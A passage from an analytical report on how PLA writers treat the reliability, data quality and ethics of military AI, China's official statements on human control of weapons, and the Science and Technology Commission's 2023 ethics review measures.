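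PLA writers had also begun to treat the user as part of the reliability problem. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that users must ask suitable questions and understand AI's limits. Other writers proposed standard courses, a library of example cases, and temporary postings to large civilian construction projects where officers could practise working with AI. Such training probably helps more against hallucinations than against adversarial samples, because an officer who knows the subject can spot a false statement but not altered pixels in an image.

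The security worries became more practical. Scholars at the PLA Army Research Institute drew up a framework for grading how vulnerable the PLA's AI systems are. Others warned that an enemy could attack the computing centres and power plants the systems depend on.

Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or uncontrolled AI, which had both worried Bresnick's authors. They suggest that PLA researchers may not appreciate these risks, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilian experts. A simpler explanation for much of the contrast is that the samples differ. Bresnick searched for papers on deterrence and strategic stability, while RAND's 16 journals include *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, where engineers have little reason to discuss how wars start. Takagi's articles, published between the two samples, warn that weapons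 may escape control, strike first by accident or outpace political leaders. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that the PLA had stopped worrying about escalation.

### Why the doubts have not slowed the PLA

Takagi examined whether the PLA was overestimating AI. Of the roughly 370 theory articles he read, 132 dealt with military uses of AI. He concluded that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers and limitations, and is betting on AI anyway because it expects AI to create new forms of war whose rules the PLA can set. One article noted that horse manure was a serious problem in London until cars replaced horses, and suggested that many problems of conventional warfare may disappear in the same way.

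The comparison is weak because cars replaced horses only once cars worked. A program that mistakes merchant ships for warships will also do so in a new form of war. Takagi himself points to the air-power theorists of the 1920s, who wrongly expected bombing alone to win wars. He also treats 132 articles by many authors as the views of one person, when some authors may have seen the dangers while others bet on AI.

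The navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*, published both caution and enthusiasm about military AI in a single series. In *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) told sailors to reject both contempt for AI and the belief that it can do anything. He argued that AI can change the form of war but not its essence, which remains political, and that people will still decide who wins. This argument draws mostly on Marxist theory rather than engineering, and it would hold even if every system worked perfectly. Zhang also expected new weapon systems to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model", which fits poorly with PLA Daily's insistence on the commander's role. A companion article by Zhao Xiangang and Su Yanqin praised unmanned forces and, according to the China Maritime Studies Institute's *New CMSI Series! Translations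 # 1 & 2* (2024), counted freedom from command and control among their advantages.

### Data and the purges

PLA Daily now often discusses bad data. Lim found about 340 articles that link AI to training data, data quality or data management, including nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. One article warned that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets.

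The newspaper also used the Chinese term for data fabrication six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, and 50 to 70 of its articles a year mention false or concealed reporting. The Central Military Commission's disciplinary rules of late 2025 condemn "fabricated training results". But no article in Lim's collection attributes bad training data to officers' fear of the purges. Lim searched for several combinations of terms and found only articles about civilian statistical fraud, enemy tampering and technical flaws.

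Censorship seems more likely than ignorance to explain most of the silence. The newspaper's writers know that bad data ruins models and that units falsify results, so they could easily infer that falsified results would ruin models. Saying so would blame Xi's own campaign for damaging the AI he wants. Censorship is still harmful, because officers cannot use the newspaper to debate a remedy for a problem they are not allowed to name there. They may be working on it in classified channels, which Lim's search could not detect.

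Lim thinks the danger is greatest for decision-support systems because they draw on readiness reports, supply records and personnel files that officers write. He thinks targeting programs trained on sensor data are much safer, since an officer can't inflate a radar return. But people often label that data, and if a unit records a missed shot as a hit to save its commander's career, the program learns the wrong lesson from a genuine image.

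## Military ethics and the priorities of the Science and Technology Commission

By the PLA's standards, an officer who reports a miss as a hit commits an ethical offence against the Party as well as damaging the PLA's data. In September 2026 the Party's leaders expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two generals who had been under investigation since January. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the investigation found that they had formed cliques, been "disloyal and dishonest to the Party" and taken bribes. PLA writers on ethics also put loyalty first, and this affects what they mean by an ethical weapon.

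### Ethics as loyalty to the Party

Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, a short review in *Frontiers in Big Data*, argues that the PLA's version of military ethics is political at root. In most armies, military ethics is largely about whom soldiers may kill and how they should treat prisoners and civilians. The PLA writers he cites base ethics on Marxism and Xi Jinping's thought, and expect it to produce soldiers who obey the Party and fight well. They hold up models such as Lei Feng, a soldier famous in Party propaganda for his selflessness, and complain that recruits care too much about individuality, money and their phones.

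Metcalf's argument about AI starts from the Party's demand for absolute control of the PLA, which the Party treats as an ethical matter. An operator who launches an autonomous weapon hands control to its software at some point, and Metcalf says current PLA doctrine does not accept this. The PLA therefore has to reconcile two conflicting aims, gaining the advantages of autonomy and giving the Party complete control. Other armies also worry about accountability, but they don't have to guarantee a party's absolute control.

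He acknowledges a gap in his evidence, since none of the texts on AI ethics he studied discusses the Party. He suggests that the authors may take the Party's role for granted. They may, but this makes his thesis hard to test, because texts that mention the Party and texts that don't would both count in its favour. The same difficulty affects Lim's finding that PLA Daily seldom defends human command in political terms. Lim warns that his count measures the language of the arguments and not their purpose, because professional duty and Party control are not separate in the PLA.

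Autonomy may also threaten the Party's control less than Metcalf thinks. A drone can't join a clique, take a bribe or refuse to fire on a crowd. A leader who distrusts his officers might well prefer drones, as long as nobody else could command them and they followed his orders. That would require secure command links, tight control over who may change the software, and reliable machines, but not a human to approve each shot. Party control is therefore a strong reason to keep AI out of supreme command, but a weak reason to keep junior officers in the loop.

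### What PLA writers count as ethical problems

Metcalf's sources on AI itself raise more familiar worries. Wu and Qiao, writing in PLA Daily in 2020, feared that troops who spend a long time on a virtual battlefield would lose their moral judgement. They also thought that intelligent weapons would make wars easier to start, and that an enemy without such weapons might turn to terrorism. Finally, they worried that it would be hard to hold anyone to account when a weapon misfires, because its designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors all share the responsibility.

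Specialists at the Academy of Military Science drew up a different list of ethical issues in 2019. It included who is responsible when a weapon destroys a civilian target by mistake, the danger of a superintelligence enslaving humanity, and leaks of personnel data through commercial AI systems. Most foreign ethicists would call the leaks a security problem, but including them makes sense if ethics covers a soldier's duty to protect the army.

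In 2021 PLA Daily printed a debate on whether unmanned systems would take the leading role in war. Liang expected them to do nearly all the fighting, with very few human casualties. Hong replied that humans must keep the "right to fire", and cited the civilians killed by American drones in Southwest Asia. He based his case on the law of war, not on anything specific to the PLA. The newspaper left the question open, and Metcalf infers that the PLA, and by extension the Party, had not decided. That is plausible, although editors generally like to print debates, and this one ran more than five years ago.

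Metcalf also theorizes that because policy is the Party's to make, PLA authors who worry about accountability summarize Western scholars who share the worry instead of making recommendations themselves. One of his examples is a 2021 paper on lethal autonomous weapons by Zhang and Yang of the National University of Defense Technology, which cited only foreign sources. It concluded that the best current weapon combines human judgement with a machine's speed. This may have been a coded recommendation, or the paper may only have been reviewing a literature that is mostly in English. It is more telling that the PLA funded the work, since this means someone there thought the ethics of autonomous weapons worth paying for. Metcalf does not say which part of the PLA provided the money.

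He found no published PLA policy on the ethics of military AI. He expected the PLA to use AI to improve existing weapons in the near term, and to field lethal autonomous weapons once it had solved the problem of control, regardless of China's public statements.

### China's public position

Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, cover a wider range of official, military and academic texts and identify three principles: a preference for ethical frameworks based on national sovereignty over universal ones, an insistence on human control under the Party's leadership, and the strategic use of ambiguity to balance international cooperation against national security. The two researchers conclude that Chinese writers debate ethics on their own political terms rather than rejecting it.

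China's diplomatic papers partly fit the point about sovereignty. In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In the passages Metcalf quotes, China asked countries to "uphold the common values of humanity" but also to "observe national or regional ethical norms". A government could use the second phrase to excuse itself from the first. But China also called in the paper for compliance with international humanitarian law, which applies to every country, so it had not given up on universal rules altogether.

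The case for deliberate ambiguity looks stronger. The 2021 paper called for human control of weapons, with human-machine interaction throughout their life cycle. That cycle includes design and testing, so a government could claim to meet this requirement with a machine that nobody supervises once it is in the air. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the United Nations by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, added that humans must be the "final subject of responsibility" and that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, but it did not define "relevant" or "control". Diplomats of all countries write like this, so the vagueness alone doesn't prove that the ambiguity is deliberate, but it leaves the PLA free to build almost anything.

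Neither this submission nor the Defence Ministry's best-known statement on the subject mentions the Party. The ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, made that statement on 11 March 2026 in reply to a reporter's question about American demands that technology companies allow the military unrestricted use of their AI, and the use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The question arose from a dispute in which, according to the Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, the US government told agencies to phase out Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use its model for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

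Jiang warned that giving algorithms power over life and death would erode ethical restraint and accountability, and might bring about the disaster in the film *The Terminator*. He said China believed that humans must have primacy in military uses of AI. In the ministry's bilingual text, the English version includes a commitment to put "all relevant weapon systems" under human control, which the Chinese version lacks. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) carried the stronger English version to foreign readers.

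A translator may have added the extra clause out of habit, since it closely follows the 2025 submission. But a PLA officer who read the statement in Chinese learned only that humans should lead, which is compatible with any of the three degrees of control. The statement is also weaker evidence because Jiang was criticizing a rival and announced no limit on any Chinese weapon. Morris and colleagues noticed more PLA commentary on America's wartime use of AI at about the same time.

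### The commission and its directors

The Science and Technology Commission has published far less about ethics than the ministry's diplomats or PLA Daily's contributors. The clearest public view from its leadership dates from 2017, when Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, its director from 2016 until about 2021, said that AI offered the PLA a chance to "overtake on the curve". The phrase comes from racing, where a slower car may pass a faster one on a bend. The United States had spent decades building its lead in carriers, stealth aircraft and trained crews. If AI made those assets less important, China would have much less catching up to do. *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, an article on the website The Strategy Bridge, quotes Liu's belief that the world was "on the eve of a new scientific and technological revolution".

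Liu argues for speed. If pausing for checks means losing the chance to overtake, the commission has a motive to treat long trials and ethical scruples as delays. His argument doesn't show that the commission did so. Liu could have wanted both fast research and careful testing, and as the head of a research body he had good reason to promote the technology.

His successor, Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe, was an expert on the information systems commanders use to control their forces. He was well placed to understand the problems of decision-support systems, but his specialism is little evidence of what he funded. Caixin Global's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026) reported in August that Zhao had disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Engineering's roster without an announcement, and that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had also dropped Liu. In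 October the Party's Central Committee confirmed Zhao's expulsion for "serious violations of discipline and law", a phrase that can cover both corruption and disloyalty. Caixin described Zhao as the former director but did not name a successor, and it is unclear who runs the commission now.

The commission has kept paying for research. A staff page at China University of Mining and Technology lists an applied defence project that the commission supported, approved in December 2025 and due to finish within a year. Asterisks replace the project's title, so its subject is unknown. Entries like this show that the commission funds work at civilian universities, but don't reveal its priorities. There is no good public evidence that the commission has explicitly asked for work on explainability, testing or human control.

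### The ethics review measures of 2023

In September 2023 the commission and nine civilian bodies, including the science, education and industry ministries, issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, which took effect that December. The measures require a committee to formally review the ethical risks of research on humans or animals, and of other research that may endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Institutions that work on AI must set up such a committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas.

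If a university team wants to build software that lets a drone choose its own route over a city and decide which vehicles to follow, the project leader first assesses the risks, then sends the university's review committee the plan, the funding source and an emergency procedure. The committee has at least seven members, including technical experts, specialists in ethics or law, both men and women, and someone from outside the university. At least five must attend, and two-thirds of those present must agree on a decision, normally within 30 days. The committee checks, among other things, whether the algorithm is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. It can approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, and it can stop the project later if the risks grow.

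This project would probably also need a second review. An annex lists seven kinds of research that outside experts must re-examine, including the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. A provincial authority or a ministry appoints at least five experts, none of them from the university's committee, and two-thirds of them must agree. The university's committee then makes the final decision. If it approves the project, the university registers the plan on a national platform within 30 days, and the committee checks the work about every six months, twice as often as for ordinary projects.

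It is uncertain whether the measures apply to military projects, which they neither mention nor exempt. Where research involves national security or state secrets, the measures only require those responsible to follow the relevant laws and regulations. One could read this as an exemption for weapons research. But the measures also forbid committee members to disclose state secrets learned during a review, which would make little sense if committees never reviewed secret projects.

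The rules probably cover defence research at civilian universities, because the industry ministry, which co-issued them, oversees several universities that work on weapons. The rules are poorly suited to the PLA's own laboratories, because only provincial authorities and ministries under the State Council, China's cabinet, can organize the second review, and the PLA answers to the Central Military Commission. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates supervision and interprets the rules, while the Science and Technology Commission appears only in the list of issuers and has no assigned task. It may have written separate rules for military laboratories and kept them secret. It is also unclear whether the Science and Technology Commission has co-issued any later rules specifically for AI.

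A weapon would be an odd project to submit to such a committee, which has to judge whether a project's goals promote human well-being. The annex's wording on autonomous systems is broad enough to cover a drone that picks its own targets, but it seems meant for self-driving cars and medical software. Even a strict committee could decide only whether the research went ahead, not whether a commander in wartime must approve each shot.

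### Do the writings influence the commission?

The public record shows that the commission's director promoted military AI in 2017, that the commission co-issued general ethics rules in 2023, and that it was still funding defence research at a civilian university in late 2025. No public document connects any of these to the PLA writings on human control, reliability or ethics, or shows that the commission started, changed or cancelled a project because of those writings. The purchasing requests for decision-support systems came from across the PLA, so they don't show the commission's preferences either.

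There are reasons to expect these writings to have some influence on the commission. It has the same superior as PLA Daily and the Academy of Military Science, and its staff could hardly advise on weapons without reading what the PLA's engineers publish. The complaints about data and testing that Bresnick collected would also be useful to a research funder. But this is an inference from organizational structure, and many officials ignore reports from people who have the same superior.

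Similar vocabulary is also weak evidence. The 2023 measures call for reliable and controllable algorithms, as do PLA writers, but Xi had already called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI at a Politburo meeting in 2018. The drafters of the measures and the PLA writers may both have copied his wording, in which case the similarity isn't evidence of any other connection between them.

Xi's instructions are a better guide to what the commission will do. On 30 July 2026 he told a Politburo study session that the PLA should make more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and gradually build an "intelligent military system". Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reports that he demanded rigorous testing and evaluation under combat conditions and insisted on the Party's absolute leadership of the armed forces. The report does not mention ethics or a commander's right to decide. Xi called combat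 capability the ultimate objective of modernization and the standard for judging it, and he wanted the PLA to meet its goals for 2027, its centenary year.

Engineers who want better trials can thus quote Xi's speech in support, because a weapon that fails in battle is no use to him, but the speech doesn't support writers who want a human to approve each attack. If the commission follows Xi's lead, it will probably spend more on realistic testing and on ensuring that machines follow commands, and be willing to give up human approval where it takes too much time. The 2027 deadline could hurt even the case for better trials, since the easiest way to field a weapon on time is to test it less.
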